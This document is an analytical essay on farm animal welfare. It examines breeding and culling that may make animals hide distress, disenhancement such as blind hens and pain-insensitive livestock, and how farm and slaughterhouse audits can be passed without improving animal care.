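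A small experiment on pigs offers some support for selecting animals by their effects on others. Camerlink and colleagues bred for one generation from pigs whose genes seemed to help or hinder their penmates' growth. The two groups of offspring grew equally fast, but the helpful group bit less, damaged fewer tails and seemed less fearful in unfamiliar situations. They were no less active overall, so they did not seem generally dulled. They also used the jute sacks in their pens less, perhaps because they had less desire to chew anything, which people who value natural behaviour might count as a loss.

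These gains are less certain to reach ordinary farms. The selection experiments used purebred hens, but most commercial hens are crossbreds, in which Ellen and colleagues report shorter survival and much larger social effects. However, egg companies that already judge roosters by the performance of small family groups are unintentionally taking social effects into account.

### Culling the animals that look unwell

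People selected animals for their behaviour long before anyone calculated a breeding value. Early herders ate the animals they could not manage and bred from the rest. Lacy and colleagues think it almost certain that people have bred laboratory rodents heavily for being easy to handle, regardless of any benefit to the animals. A farmer who culls cows because they limp, or ewes because they look miserable, might be selecting for animals that hide their pain.

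None of the experiments above tested this, so the argument for it is based on how selection works. If cows inherit differences in both how healthy their feet are and how readily they limp, culling the limping ones will favour both healthier feet and a tendency to limp less readily. Which of the two changes more depends on how much each varies and how they are genetically related, as in the breeding calculation for pigs.

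Culling is usually a weak form of selection. Take the invented herd where feeling distress and showing it were independent. If the company removed only the 10% of pigs that looked most distressed, instead of breeding from the calmest-looking 20%, selection would be about one seventh as strong, so the same change in the score would take about seven generations instead of one. Three quarters of that change would still come from a reduced readiness to show distress.

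Culling a cow that has already had five calves affects later generations less than culling a heifer before she breeds, because the cow has passed on her genes. Chickens raised for meat do not normally become parents, so removing sick-looking birds from a broiler shed cannot change the genes of the next flock. A few global companies control pig and poultry breeding, and culling in these species could change later generations only if it removed the companies' own breeding animals. The risk is more plausible in sheep and beef cattle, since many British pedigree breeders of both choose their animals without a formal breeding index.

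Researchers could test whether animals are hiding pain by comparing how they look with the physical cause of their pain. They might keep two lines of sheep, culling those that limp from one line and random animals from the other. After several generations, a vet who didn't know which line each sheep came from would examine their feet. If sheep from the first line had worse sores than sheep from the second that limped as much, they would probably be hiding more pain. If they limped less only because they had fewer sores, the culling would have improved their feet.

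None of this is a reason to keep a suffering animal alive. The farmer can treat or kill it and still record what was wrong with it, so that breeding decisions about its relatives depend on the disease rather than on how ill the animal looked.

### Selection by DNA and sensors

The expense of watching thousands of animals has limited breeding for behaviour. Genomic selection reduces the cost. Researchers record a trait in a large group of animals, read their DNA and estimate how each of many genetic markers relates to the trait. A company can then choose parents using DNA samples alone, often while the animals are too young to show the behaviour.

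D'Eath and colleagues recommend checking such predictions against the actual behaviour of some animals every two or three generations, and separately in each breed or country. This would reveal whether the markers had stopped predicting behaviour, but not whether the animals were showing less distress without feeling less, because their behaviour would still match the prediction. A company would also need to check some animals for the state it cares about, for example by examining their feet or measuring how long their heart rates stay high after a scare.

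Sensors and cameras could reduce the cost of recording behaviour. An automatic timer can measure how fast cattle leave a crush, and image analysis can score feather loss in hens or skin wounds in pigs. Machines can apply the same standard on every farm, which would help with inconsistent scoring. But a low score would still not show that an animal feels little distress. A camera that counts pacing would give the same low reading for a contented mink and for one that spends the day hiding in its nest box. Mason and Kitchenham's rule against using repetitive behaviour to compare individuals or strains would also apply, and breeders make exactly those comparisons.

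Cameras would be more useful for recording which hen pecks which. Ellen and colleagues reject breeding from observed pecking partly because it takes too much labour, and automation might remove that obstacle. They also object that a count of the pecks a hen gives leaves out how her own genes affect her risk of being pecked to death. A company using cameras would therefore still have to record which hens died.

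## Altering animals so that they suffer less

Family selection took several generations to reduce deadly pecking among hens, but a mutation that makes chickens blind seemed to end it at once. In 1985 Ali and Cheng compared hens from a naturally blind line with sighted hens and saw no feather pecking or cannibalism among the blind ones. *Staying Good While Playing God* (Sandoe, Nielsen and colleagues, 1999) reports that the blind hens also laid about 13% more eggs and ate about 25% less feed. Ali and Cheng thought the mutation worth exploring for egg farms. No breeding company had taken up the idea by 2014, but blind hens became the standard example of disenhancement, the breeding or engineering of animals to lack a capacity, such as sight or pain, so that they suffer less in given conditions.

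People may object to blind hens for either of two reasons. They may think that the hens are no better off. A blind hen keeps her feathers, but she may be hungry or lost. Her good plumage is then misleading, which is a Goodhart effect if someone has been rewarding good plumage. Alternatively, they may accept that the hen feels better but object that she has lost something else, such as her nature or her dignity. That is not a Goodhart effect, because her plumage was a fair guide to how she feels. The dispute is then about whether welfare, or welfare alone, is the right goal, which evidence about how hens feel cannot settle.

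### The blind hens' challenge

The veterinary scientist John Webster used blind hens in 2011 to argue that utilitarianism is not enough, even for animals. Sandøe, Hocking and colleagues (2014), in *The Blind Hens’ Challenge*, restate his argument roughly as follows:

1. If only welfare matters, then any change to farm animals that improves their welfare is superior to the way farms treat animals now.
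2. Breeding blind hens for egg farms would improve the hens' welfare.
3. But breeding blind hens is not superior to the way farms treat hens now.
4. Therefore it is not true that only welfare matters.

They take "welfare" to mean how the animals feel. They also take egg farming for granted and ask only whether blind hens would improve it.

They accept the first premise but point out that a change can be better than present practice without being the right choice, because an even better option may be available.

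One defence of the third premise, which makes the moral claim, is that most people would think it wrong to breed blind hens, as the philosopher Paul Thompson argued in 2007. Sandøe and colleagues reply that what people think cannot establish a moral claim. Besides, people who object to breeding blind hens might not deny that it would be better than what farms do now. Many people view "enriched" cages, which have perches and a nest, in this way. They may accept that hens fare better in these cages than in bare ones, and that fewer die than in many cage-free flocks, yet oppose the cages because they might delay a free-range system with equally few deaths.

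Someone who cares only about welfare can oppose using blind hens for the same reason. Sandøe and colleagues set two conditions for this objection: a better solution must be likely to emerge if farmers do not use blind hens, and using them must be likely to hinder that solution. Family selection makes the first condition plausible, since it reduced deaths in some experiments without blinding the hens. But the objection depends on a forecast about the egg industry. If the forecast proved wrong and blind hens did feel better, someone who cared only about welfare would have to accept them.

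### What blindness does to chickens

The second premise, that blind hens would be better off, rested for years on Ali and Cheng's study, which followed the birds only from 20 to 28 weeks of age. In *Investigating the importance of vision in poultry*, Collins, Forkman and colleagues (2011) compared 20 chicks that hatched blind because of a different mutation with 20 sighted chicks from the same parents. They kept the blind and sighted chicks in separate pens and filmed them for three hours when they were six weeks old.

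The blind chicks pecked at the ground and other surfaces in 12% of observations, compared with 35% for the sighted chicks. They sat more and preened about twice as much, which can be a sign of frustration in chickens. They also stayed further apart, averaging 43 centimetres from their nearest neighbour instead of 28, and were less likely to do the same thing at the same time. In 3% of observations they walked in circles, pecked at the air or moved their heads from side to side while facing the ceiling. The observers never recorded this in the sighted chicks.

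Blind and sighted chicks both weighed 40 grams at hatching, but by six weeks the blind ones averaged 452 grams and the sighted ones 488. The researchers helped the blind chicks find food and water, which nobody would do on a farm with thousands of birds, but five blind chicks in one pen still died within the first week.

The odd movements are weaker evidence than they seem. The researchers picked out the blind chicks by their behaviour, including these same movements, so the difference between the groups partly reflects how the chicks were chosen. This problem does not affect the weights, which were not used to choose them.

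The blind chicks seemed to fare better in one test. The researchers put each chick alone in one half of a box for two minutes, with its penmates in the other half. The partition was either wire mesh or solid wood, which blocked the sight of the others but not their sound or smell. Isolated chicks give distress calls, or peeps.

| Age and partition | Peeps by blind chicks | Peeps by sighted chicks |
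|---|---|---|
| 1–3 days, mesh | 113 | 55 |
| 1–3 days, solid wood | 147 | 212 |
| 28–30 days, mesh | 7 | 4 |
| 28–30 days, solid wood | 13 | 112 |

The blind chicks called much less than sighted chicks when behind solid wood, especially when they were older. Collins and colleagues suggest that the blind chicks may have wanted company less, or may have been so distressed that they stopped trying to regain it, as very frightened chickens can do. The researchers prefer the first explanation because the blind chicks behaved much the same behind mesh as behind wood, and so seemed hardly aware of the others.

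But blind chicks cannot see their penmates through mesh either, so the two tests were nearly the same for them. Their equal calling in both shows that they did not notice the difference, but not how much they minded being alone. The youngest blind chicks called about twice as much behind mesh as the sighted ones did, so they were hardly indifferent. The older blind chicks were quiet, but they may still have been distressed. If they did care less about company, they probably also got less comfort from it.

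A later study by Haldane and others, unpublished when Sandøe and colleagues described it, followed birds into adulthood. Nearly 30% of chicks blind from hatching died, compared with 4% of sighted chicks. The study also included a strain that can see at hatching but goes blind before adulthood. Adult hens of this strain spent 13.6% of their time pecking at their surroundings, compared with 8.2% for hens blind from hatching and 21.2% for sighted hens. The late-blind strain also weighed less than normal from two weeks of age, although being able to see at hatching might be expected to help chicks learn to eat.

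Sandøe and colleagues conclude that blind hens probably have worse welfare than similar sighted birds, so the second premise is false. Four of them also worked on the 2011 experiment, so the argument and the evidence come largely from the same people. Their conclusion is reasonable for ordinary flocks, but it depends on how the sighted birds live. Ali and Cheng's sighted hens may have suffered badly from pecking, and Collins and colleagues accept that blindness could be the lesser evil in a flock like that.

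Some invented numbers show why both studies could be right. Suppose that, on a perfectly accurate welfare scale, sighted hens score 6 in a calm flock and 2 in a violent flock, where pecking is severe, while blind hens score 3 in either. Blindness then lowers a hen's score by three points in the calm flock and raises it by one in the violent flock. A farmer with a violent flock who compares only blind and sighted hens will think that blindness helps, though calming the flock would help four times as much. If he judges by feathers alone, he will also miss the hunger and collisions that keep the blind hens at 3.

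An opponent of welfare-only views could reply that these views avoid endorsing blind hens only because the results happened to be poor, and that another alteration might improve welfare and still be wrong. Sandøe and colleagues answer with the philosopher R. M. Hare's distinction between everyday moral judgement and critical reflection. In everyday life it makes sense to recoil from blind hens, because quick technical fixes to biological problems usually fail. On reflection, though, people should ask what is wrong with an alteration that works when nothing better is available. Sandøe and colleagues think the objectors then bear the burden of proof, since their objection would leave more suffering in the world.

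This explains why someone might have the intuition even if only welfare matters, but it does not show that the intuition is mistaken. People who already believe that other things matter will not accept that they have the burden of proof.

### Rollin's rule

The philosopher Bernard Rollin urged farmers to respect an animal's *telos*, meaning its nature and the needs that come with it, but he had no objection in principle to changing that nature. "Telos is not sacred," he wrote in 1995; "what is sacred are the interests that follow from it." On this view, a keeper should let a hen nest if she wants to, but Rollin would see no moral problem with breeding a contented hen that had no wish to nest, provided that the change did not endanger other animals, people or the environment.

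He called his test for such changes the conservation of welfare. Engineered animals should be no worse off than their parent stock would be without the engineering, and ideally better off (quoted in Shriver 2009, *Knocking Out Pain in Livestock*). This test directly addresses the complaint that welfare did not improve, and it would rule out the chicks that Collins and colleagues studied unless the alternative was very bad.

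Rollin's test compares altered animals only with unaltered animals in the same conditions, so the standard drops when conditions get worse. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that hens start with a welfare of 5. A farmer crowds them, and it falls to 3. A breeder then produces hens that mind crowding less, and it rises to 4. Because the birds seem calm, the farmer crowds them further, and it falls to 2. Another alteration raises it to 3. Both alterations pass the test, because each left the hens better off than hens without it in the same shed, but welfare has fallen from 5 to 3. To prevent this, someone would have to compare each new generation with hens in the original conditions as well.

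### Livestock that do not mind pain

Shriver argued that genetic engineering might remove much of the suffering in factory farming. He starts from the premise that pain has two parts. The sensory part is where it hurts, how strongly, and whether the pain is sharp or burning, while the affective part is how much the person minds. Patients on morphine, and patients with damage to a brain region called the anterior cingulate cortex, often report that they still feel pain but that it bothers them less.

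He cites two experiments on mice. In one, researchers bred mice without two enzymes that help strengthen connections between nerve cells in the anterior cingulate. The mice reacted normally to a hot surface, but after an injection of formalin, an irritant, they licked the sore paw much less over the next few hours. Injecting the anterior cingulate with a chemical that boosts the missing signal brought the licking back. In the other experiment, mice that lacked a substance called P311 were as sensitive to heat and pressure as normal mice. Normal mice learn to avoid a place where they have been in pain from formalin, but these mice did not.

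If Shriver reads these results correctly, the altered mice are the reverse of stoic animals. They flinch as before but suffer less, so an inspector who counted flinches would see no improvement. But the P311 result could also mean that the mice still hate the pain and fail to learn where it happened. Researchers could test for this by checking whether such mice still learn to avoid places associated with other unpleasant things, such as a frightening noise. Without a check like this, a company could breed animals that suffer as much as ever but no longer show it on one of the best tests for suffering.

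Shriver argues that people ought to prevent unnecessary suffering and that factory farms cause a great deal of it. He thinks too few people will give up meat to end it. Meat consumption per person in the United States rose from 190 pounds in 1975, when Peter Singer published *Animal Liberation*, to 222 pounds in 2007. Shriver concludes that farms should switch to animals that suffer less if people would eat the meat and producing it cost little more. He stresses that several of these claims are empirical and could be false. He would prefer people to stop eating factory-farmed meat, and he thinks meat grown from cells would be better than altered animals because it would leave no doubt about suffering.

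Shriver considers several objections. One is that animals that do not learn to avoid harm may injure themselves more. He answers that their immediate reactions would protect them in many situations, but concedes that farmers might need to take extra precautions. Defenders of animal rights will object that farming violates the animals' rights however little they suffer. Shriver accepts that this may be so, but thinks that if farming continues anyway, it is better to violate their rights without also making them suffer. Another objection is that altered animals are unnatural. Shriver replies that farm animals were unnatural long before genetic engineering, and cites Singer and Jim Mason's example of the turkey whose breast is so large that it can reproduce only by artificial insemination.

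His answer on rough handling is weaker. He admits that workers may be more careless or cruel with animals they believe cannot suffer from pain, and that this would be serious if the animals could still feel fear or depression. Kazez (2009), in *knock out meat continued*, thinks he should worry more. Even if workers learn that the new livestock feel less pain rather than none, she expects the belief to make them less restrained. The animals could then suffer from the rougher treatment, including from whatever pain they can still feel. Neither has data on how workers would behave, but the worry is plausible, and workers could also become rougher with any animal that looks calmer than it is.

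Removing pain could also impair maternal care. Shriver notes that mother mammals with damage to the anterior cingulate stop responding to their young's cries. He mentions this as a possible benefit for dairy cows, which show distress when farmers take their calves away. But for a beef cow that raises her own calf, it would be a loss to both animals.

### The intuition and the arguments for it

In 2008 Thompson described disenhancement as a philosophical conundrum. The main theories of animal ethics seem to permit it, and it would help animals that will otherwise suffer in unsuitable surroundings. Yet people still feel that it is wrong, and he found their arguments poor. He tentatively suggested that the fault might lie in the character of the people who do it. In *Public attitudes toward the use of technology*, Ryan and Weary quote his list of the vices involved: "pride, of arrogance, of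 coldness and of calculating venality".

That description may fit a company that blinds hens to save on feed, but it does not fit a breeder who has tried everything else and wants the birds to stop killing each other. An objection to motives is also more about the breeder than the hen, and it would no longer apply if someone did the same thing out of compassion.

Other objectors appeal to the animal itself. Webster regards some treatment as an insult to an animal's telos, or nature, even when nobody can show that the animal suffers. Sandøe and colleagues reply that a hen from a blind line has a different telos from a sighted hen, so keeping her in the dark does not frustrate her telos. Webster could answer that the proper standard is the nature of her species, or of the jungle fowl from which it descends. That answer is a form of perfectionism, the view that a good life consists in doing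 well as the kind of creature one is, whether or not it feels good. Sandøe and colleagues object that nobody has explained why a loss should matter morally if it matters neither to the animal nor to anyone else. This is a strong challenge, but a committed perfectionist would deny that a loss has to be felt to matter.

Appealing to rights does not help the objector much either, because a hen from a blind line, unlike a sighted hen that someone blinds, never had sight to lose. Without the breeding decision, a different hen would have hatched. The same point weakens one argument for blind hens, since breeding them does not benefit any particular hen. Sandoe and colleagues reasoned similarly in 1999 that different breeding would probably not have been better for a cow with calving problems, because that cow would not have existed. Supporters of blind hens have to argue that a world with these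 hens is better than one with the hens that would otherwise have hatched, which utilitarians can do more easily than people who think in terms of rights.

The 1999 paper proposed that breeders should try to increase the total quality of life, but not by sacrificing individual animals or depriving them of natural abilities such as sight. Peter Sandøe was the first author of both papers, but the 2014 paper found no principled reason to draw a line at blindness.

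Appeals to dignity have some legal standing. Swiss animal welfare law, as Ryan and Weary describe it, treats humiliating an animal, excessively using it as a mere instrument, and substantially interfering with its appearance or abilities as violations of its dignity. Some philosophers hold that violating an animal's dignity can wrong it even if it cannot notice. But one of them, Humphreys, also ties violations of dignity to actions that bring the animal no benefit, and disenhancement is meant to reduce the animal's suffering. On her view, the dignity objection would therefore depend on whether the alteration does reduce suffering, which makes it the same as the welfare objection.

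A more practical objection is that disenhancement is the wrong kind of solution. Devolder compares two ways to protect pigs from a respiratory disease. Breeders could edit the pigs' genes to make them resistant, or farmers could give them more room, which would reduce both infection and stress. Someone who cares only about welfare can agree that more room is better and still support gene editing if farmers won't provide the room, because the pigs would otherwise be left ill.

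### What members of the public think

Between December 2019 and January 2020, Ryan and Weary surveyed people in the United States and Canada and analysed 747 responses. Each person read about one of three technologies and rated it from 1 (very wrong to do) to 7 (very right to do). The average rating was 2.5 for chickens born blind, 2.6 for farm animals born unable to feel pain, fear or pleasure, and 3.7 for meat grown in a laboratory, which is slightly below the midpoint of 4.

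The survey confirms that people dislike disenhancement but doesn't show which of the two complaints they have. Of the respondents who read that blind chickens live much like sighted ones and are less likely to peck each other harmfully, only 8.6% named the animals among those who would benefit. Most may have doubted that the hens would be better off, and the experiments on chicks suggest this doubt was justified. Respondents who thought a technology failed to respect the dignity of life rated it much lower, which fits the other complaint. But people who already think a technology is wrong may also be more likely to say it fails to respect dignity.

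In written comments, some people refused to choose between blind chickens and trimmed beaks, and said that farmers should keep the birds in better conditions. A respondent who had read about the unfeeling animals objected in a similar way: "Animals shouldn't have to change; people and their methods should." Others asked about blind chickens accepted them reluctantly, as better than birds pecking each other to death. Ryan and Weary warn that when a survey offers only two options, people may pick the less bad one without finding it acceptable.

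People who care most about animals may oppose reducing animals' capacity to suffer. A post on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics reports that vegetarians and members of animal protection groups strongly opposed pain-free laboratory animals in an earlier survey. In Ryan and Weary's sample, meat-eaters and non-meat-eaters gave similar ratings to the blind and unfeeling animals, but there were few non-meat-eaters.

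A survey could separate the two complaints by first asking people how well they think the altered animals would feel, and then asking whether it would be right to create them. If people who were convinced that the animals would be happier still called creating them wrong, they would be objecting to something other than welfare.

### The verdict under each account of welfare

On the account that equates welfare with health and functioning, blind hens have poor welfare. They keep their feathers and may lay well, but more of them die young, and a hen that cannot see is not functioning properly for its species. Livestock that do not mind pain are harder to judge. They might stay as healthy as other animals in a narrow pen, where they have little chance to hurt themselves, but in a field they could neglect an injury or return to whatever caused it. Pain is more useful in better surroundings, so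 on this account the alteration makes most sense on the worst farms.

If welfare is how life feels to the animal, nothing rules out disenhancement in principle, and each case depends on the evidence. Switching a reasonably calm flock to the blind strains tested so far would probably lower welfare. Cows and pigs that truly minded pain less would be better off, unless rougher handling or tighter crowding cancelled the benefit. Animals that felt nothing would have no welfare, good or bad. Replacing ordinary animals with them would be an improvement only if the ordinary animals' lives contained more suffering than pleasure. Someone who thinks that hens on a good farm enjoy their lives should therefore regard replacing them with unfeeling hens as a loss.

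This account becomes more permissive if it is changed slightly, so that welfare consists in getting what one wants. If a breeder removed the desire to scratch in litter, a hen without litter would have no frustrated desire, so she would lose nothing. On the feelings account, she would still lose the pleasure of scratching. The blind hens were probably worse off even on the desire account. They went on pecking at the ground, though less than sighted hens did, so they probably still wanted to explore surroundings they could not see.

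People who value natural living have the strongest grounds for objecting to such alterations, but only if they take the species as their standard. A hen that cannot see food, follow her flock or find her way to a perch cannot use many of the adaptations of her species, however content she is. If the standard is the nature of the individual bird, as Rollin's remarks suggest, then a hen bred to want only what a bare shed can provide would be living a natural life there.

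## Farms and slaughterhouses managed to pass inspection

A farmer who expects an inspection next month doesn't have time to breed different hens. He can take better care of the hens he has, or he can prepare whatever the inspector will check. Preparing for the inspection may or may not improve the hens' care, depending on what the inspector checks and the cheapest way to pass.

### What a pass is worth

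An audit compares a farm or slaughterhouse with a written standard. In England the standard may come from the law or from a farm assurance scheme, a private body that certifies farms. Main, Mullan and colleagues (2012) explain in *Welfare outcomes assessment in laying hen farm assurance schemes* that most British schemes exist at least partly to assure shoppers and retailers that farms meet welfare standards. The people who do the scoring include government vets, council inspectors, private certifiers and general auditors from the agency that pays farm subsidies. Escobar and Demeritt (2016) report in *Paperwork and the decoupling of audit and animal welfare* that a British livestock farm could face 26 different government inspections from eight agencies, in addition to any private ones.

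Certification is officially voluntary, but the big retailers require it. Members of approved schemes also get fewer government inspections. The legal penalties for bad records were mild when Escobar and Demeritt did their research. A careless breach cost a farm 3% of its European subsidy, and random subsidy inspections reached barely 1% of farms. Certification therefore probably mattered more to many farmers than the legal penalties did.

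Some buyers run their own audits. When a restaurant chain audits the slaughterhouses that supply its beef, it picks the standard, sends or hires the auditors, and can drop a plant that fails.

### Records kept for the inspector

The British government commissioned Escobar and Demeritt's study because poor record-keeping was by far the most common breach of animal welfare rules in England, and nobody knew why. They interviewed 25 pig and dairy farmers and 6 inspectors, visited 16 farms to look at the records, and read the official guidance. The farmers were volunteers from the two livestock sectors with the best record-keeping, so the problems are probably worse elsewhere.

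The law required farmers to record the deaths they found each time they inspected their animals. Inspectors also wanted them to study these records and ask, for example, why mortality had doubled from 3% to 6%. Few farmers did. One said the information was in his cattle movement book, but it would take him a good hour to list a year's deaths. Others thought their losses were too low to worry about or were mostly bad luck. Pig farmers had trouble counting deaths, because dead piglets disappear into the straw and disturbing a sow to count her litter can kill more piglets. The law did not require farmers to record an animal's age or where it died, so a farmer who did study his records might not have learned much.

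Medicine records began as a way to keep drug residues out of food. Inspectors checked that the farmer had waited long enough between treating an animal and selling its meat or milk. Welfare inspectors later began to use the same records as evidence that sick animals were getting treatment. One inspector told the researchers that the only way to know whether a farmer was doing a good job was to see that he was giving a lot of treatments. But a farmer may also give many treatments because the herd is sickly, or few because the animals are healthy. The records also list batches and doses, which makes it hard to follow the history of a single cow. The study also describes a medicine book with many different dates, all written in the same silver ink. The inspector concluded that the farmer had filled it in the day before.

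The third document, the farm health plan, was voluntary. The government spent nearly £3 million promoting it as a way for farmers and vets to set targets together. None of the 25 farmers had any practical use for theirs. One needed the farm manager to remind him what it was, and another searched his files and decided it must be at home. Inspectors still took the plan seriously. One said that even if 30% of a farm's animals were lame, the plan was evidence that the farmer was doing something about it. It could also help the farmer's defence if the case went to court.

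Escobar and Demeritt call this "decoupling" and distinguish two kinds. In policy-practice decoupling, people ignore the rule, as when a farmer keeps no proper record of deaths. In means-ends decoupling, they follow the rule but it does not achieve its purpose. For example, a farmer can list every dose correctly and file a health plan each year without treating any animal differently. Better enforcement could reduce the first kind but would do little about the second.

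Neither kind requires dishonesty. Escobar and Demeritt found no systematic gaming, and they point out that farmers had little to gain from it because the penalties were so weak. Temple Grandin, an animal scientist who designed welfare audits for slaughterhouses, did find dishonesty in the American meat industry. She writes in *How to Work with Large Meat Buyers to Improve Animal Welfare* that in forty years she has seen "every method there is for creating fake paperwork".

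The inspectors' rule of thumb was that a farm with complete, up-to-date records is usually a good farm. That may have been true when only farmers who wanted records kept them. Once every farmer needs a health plan to keep his certificate, having one is weaker evidence of how he treats his animals, which would be a Goodhart effect. The researchers did not assess any animals, so they could not measure how much weaker. They also did not test the farmers' claim that a good stockman sees trouble before any record could show it. That may be true of a cow that stops eating, but it is harder to believe of a death rate that rises slowly over two years.

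### A chain for the pigs

Pigs root, chew and explore even when they have plenty to eat, and pigs with nothing to chew are more likely to bite each other's tails. EU law therefore requires farmers to give pigs, at all times, a "sufficient quantity" of material for "proper investigation and manipulation activities". Suitable materials include hay, straw, peat, sawdust, mushroom compost and wood.

The European Commission's *Best practices with a view to the prevention of routine tail-docking* (2016) gives a non-binding ranking of the materials. Straw, hay and root vegetables are optimal when farmers provide them as bedding, and can be enough on their own. Natural rope, shredded paper and cylinders of compressed straw are suboptimal, so pigs should have something else as well. Chains and hard plastic pipes are of "marginal interest". They may distract a pig, but they do not meet its needs and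 should never be the only material in the pen.

Many pigs live on slatted floors, where dung falls through the gaps into a slurry system that loose material can block. Chains appeal to farmers because they don't block the system, last for years and cost little. The Commission reports that some farmers manage well with straw on partly slatted floors, but they have to chop it, put it in racks and adapt their equipment.

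In July 2007 the Netherlands tried to tighten the rule by requiring farmers to provide more than a metal chain, but many responded by attaching a hard ball or a piece of plastic pipe to the chain they already had. *Expert opinion on metal chains and other indestructible objects as proper enrichment* (2019) describes balls that hung dry and gathered dust. By the end of 2010 its first author, who had worked on the subject for years, had concluded from his own visits and student projects that the pigs' welfare had most probably not improved as the law intended. That is thin evidence for a whole country, but other pig experts share his low opinion of the objects. *Providing Effective Environmental Enrichment to Pigs* (2019) reports a consensus that such additions improve a chain only marginally, and raises the concern that a ball too wide for a pig's mouth may frustrate the animal.

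The share of pig pens that pass an inspection for enrichment depends heavily on what the inspector asks. *Evaluation of a scheme to identify risks for tail biting in pigs* (2024) classified the material in 158 pens according to the Commission's ranking. Only 19 pens (12%) had none, so an inspector who asked whether there was any enrichment would have passed the other 88%. An inspector who followed the Commission's advice and also rejected the 102 pens with only marginal objects would have passed at most 37 (23%), and only five pens contained anything optimal.

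Figures for whole countries are much less reliable. In *Phasing out pig tail docking in the EU*, De Briyne, Berg and colleagues (2018) collected estimates of the share of pigs with suitable material from 57 respondents in 24 countries. The average estimate was 67%, but the seven Belgian respondents gave figures from 10% to 100%, and the five Spanish ones from 5% to 100%. Respondents from the same country were presumably looking at similar farms and disagreeing about what counts as suitable. All three German respondents put the figure at 90% or more, although *Providing Effective Environmental Enrichment to Pigs* names Germany as a country where small balls on chains are common.

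Even a good enrichment material can be useless to pigs. Guidance from EURCAW-Pigs, a European reference centre for pig welfare, shows a nearly empty hay rack and a jute sack so dirty that the pigs have lost interest in it. Wemelsfelder (2025) similarly writes in *Animal agency* that farm animals in general may never use the objects people give them, or may soon stop.

Under the Commission's method, the inspector counts the active pigs exploring enrichment (A) and those nosing or chewing other pigs, the floor or the fittings (B), then calculates A ÷ (A + B). This is much better than checking whether an object is present, but pigs exploring chains and balls count towards A. A pen where six pigs chew a chain and six chew their neighbours scores 50%, the same as if the first six were rooting in straw. Pigs also explore anything new, so a farmer could raise the score by hanging up a new toy on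 the morning of the inspection. The Commission recommends checking other welfare indicators too, which would help with both problems.

### Scoring the slaughterhouse

The case for audits is strongest in American slaughterhouses. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture hired Grandin to develop a simple way of assessing how plants handled and killed their animals. Her system, which she sets out in *Animal Welfare Audits for Cattle, Pigs, and Chickens* (2020), has five main measures for cattle and pigs:

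- the share that workers stun correctly at the first attempt, usually with a captive bolt gun in the case of cattle, which should knock the animal unconscious at once
- the share that stay unconscious afterwards
- the share that moo, bellow or squeal during handling and stunning
- the share that slip or fall
- the share that workers move with an electric prod.

The auditor answers yes or no for each animal. A plant must pass all five measures, and it fails outright if the auditor sees an act of abuse, such as beating an animal or dragging a conscious one that cannot walk. Auditors can learn the system in a day-and-a-half workshop, followed by three visits with an experienced colleague.

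Around 1999 McDonald's and other restaurant chains began to require these audits. Grandin gives before-and-after results for two of the measures in cattle.

| | 1996 survey | 1999, start of restaurant audits | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stunned with one shot, average plant | 89.5% | 96.2% | 98.6% |
| Stunned with one shot, worst plant | 80% | 84% | 92% |
| Plants that passed on stunning | 30% | 90% | 98% |
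| Cattle that vocalized, average plant | 9% | 2.4% | 2.0% |
| Cattle that vocalized, worst plant | 32% | 17% | 6% |
| Plants that passed on vocalization (3% or less) | 33% | 71% | 86% |

The first stun-gun shot failed on about one animal in ten in 1996, but only about one in seventy by 2003. Most plants improved by maintaining their stun guns, laying non-slip floors, retraining staff, and moving lights to remove the shadows and reflections that made cattle balk. Of the 75 beef and pork plants in the first audits, only three had to install expensive equipment to pass.

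Better stunning is unlikely to be an illusion, because a failed shot harms the animal however readily it shows its feelings. Vocalization scores do depend on how readily cattle show their feelings, but a slaughterhouse doesn't breed or raise the cattle and has them only briefly, so it has little chance to make them stoic. Its main way of making them quieter is to stop hurting and frightening them.

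The figures are weaker evidence of what caused the improvement. They are Grandin's own, for a system she designed and helped the restaurants introduce, and there was no comparison group of plants without audits. The 1996 figures come from just ten plants for stunning and six for vocalization, compared with 41 plants in 1999 and 50 in 2003, so the later samples may have contained better plants. Most of the average improvement had already happened by the first restaurant audits, including 6.7 of the 9.1 percentage points for stunning. Plants may have improved because they knew the audits were coming, or because the industry had adopted Grandin's scoring in its own guidelines in 1997. The changes between 1999 and 2003 are better evidence for the effect of the audits themselves. These changes were largest among the worst plants, with the worst plant's vocalization score falling from 17% to 6%.

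The audits worked partly because the pass marks were strict. Grandin says the industry accepted these pass marks in 1997 because it did not realise major buyers would adopt them. As more companies took up auditing, she found the worst producers joining committees to weaken the standards, which could improve audit results without better treatment of animals or falsified records. One pork committee discussed a farm audit that a producer could pass with 10% of his sows emaciated.

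### Feathers on British hens

In 2011 two British assurance schemes began to inspect hens as well as henhouses. The RSPCA, an animal charity, and the Soil Association, which certifies organic farms, did this through AssureWel, a project with the University of Bristol. At the annual audit, an assessor walked through the farm's oldest flock and scored 50 birds from ten areas for feather loss on two parts of the body. Feather loss comes mostly from pecking.

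*Animal welfare initiatives improve feather cover of cage-free laying hens* (Mullan, Szmaragd and colleagues, 2016) compared 830 farms in the first year with 743 in the second. The share of hens with feather loss on the back and vent fell from 33.1% to 22.7%, and the share with loss on the head and neck fell from 31.8% to 20.8%. Severe feather loss also fell. If the same happened across Britain's 18 million cage-free hens, about 1.8 million more of them had all their feathers.

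Changes in the flocks, the sample of farms or the area scored do not explain the result. In both years, the flocks averaged 45 weeks old and 79% had trimmed beaks. The result also held among the 329 farms that assessors visited twice. During the first year, the schemes widened the back region to include the vent, which should have made the later figures worse, if anything.

Mortality did worsen, averaging 7.2% in the previous flocks of farms assessed in the first year and 9.1% for those assessed in the second. If the hens with the fewest feathers had died, the survivors would look better. But even if the second year's flocks had lost two extra birds in every hundred, both with bare backs, feather loss on the back would have fallen by only about 1.4 percentage points, and it actually fell by more than ten. Mullan and colleagues regard the mortality as similar to the 8% in other studies of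 free-range flocks.

The researchers acknowledge that they don't know why feather cover improved. There was again no control group, and during the same period the government was threatening to ban beak trimming in 2016, egg companies were setting up their own monitoring, and the farming press was full of advice on pecking. In the second year, 59% of farmers said they had made changes to improve welfare. Only one type of change, adding things to peck at in the house, was associated with less feather loss, and only on the head and neck. That association could be due to chance, because so many types of change were tested. The assessors also knew which year it was and may have hoped to see progress.

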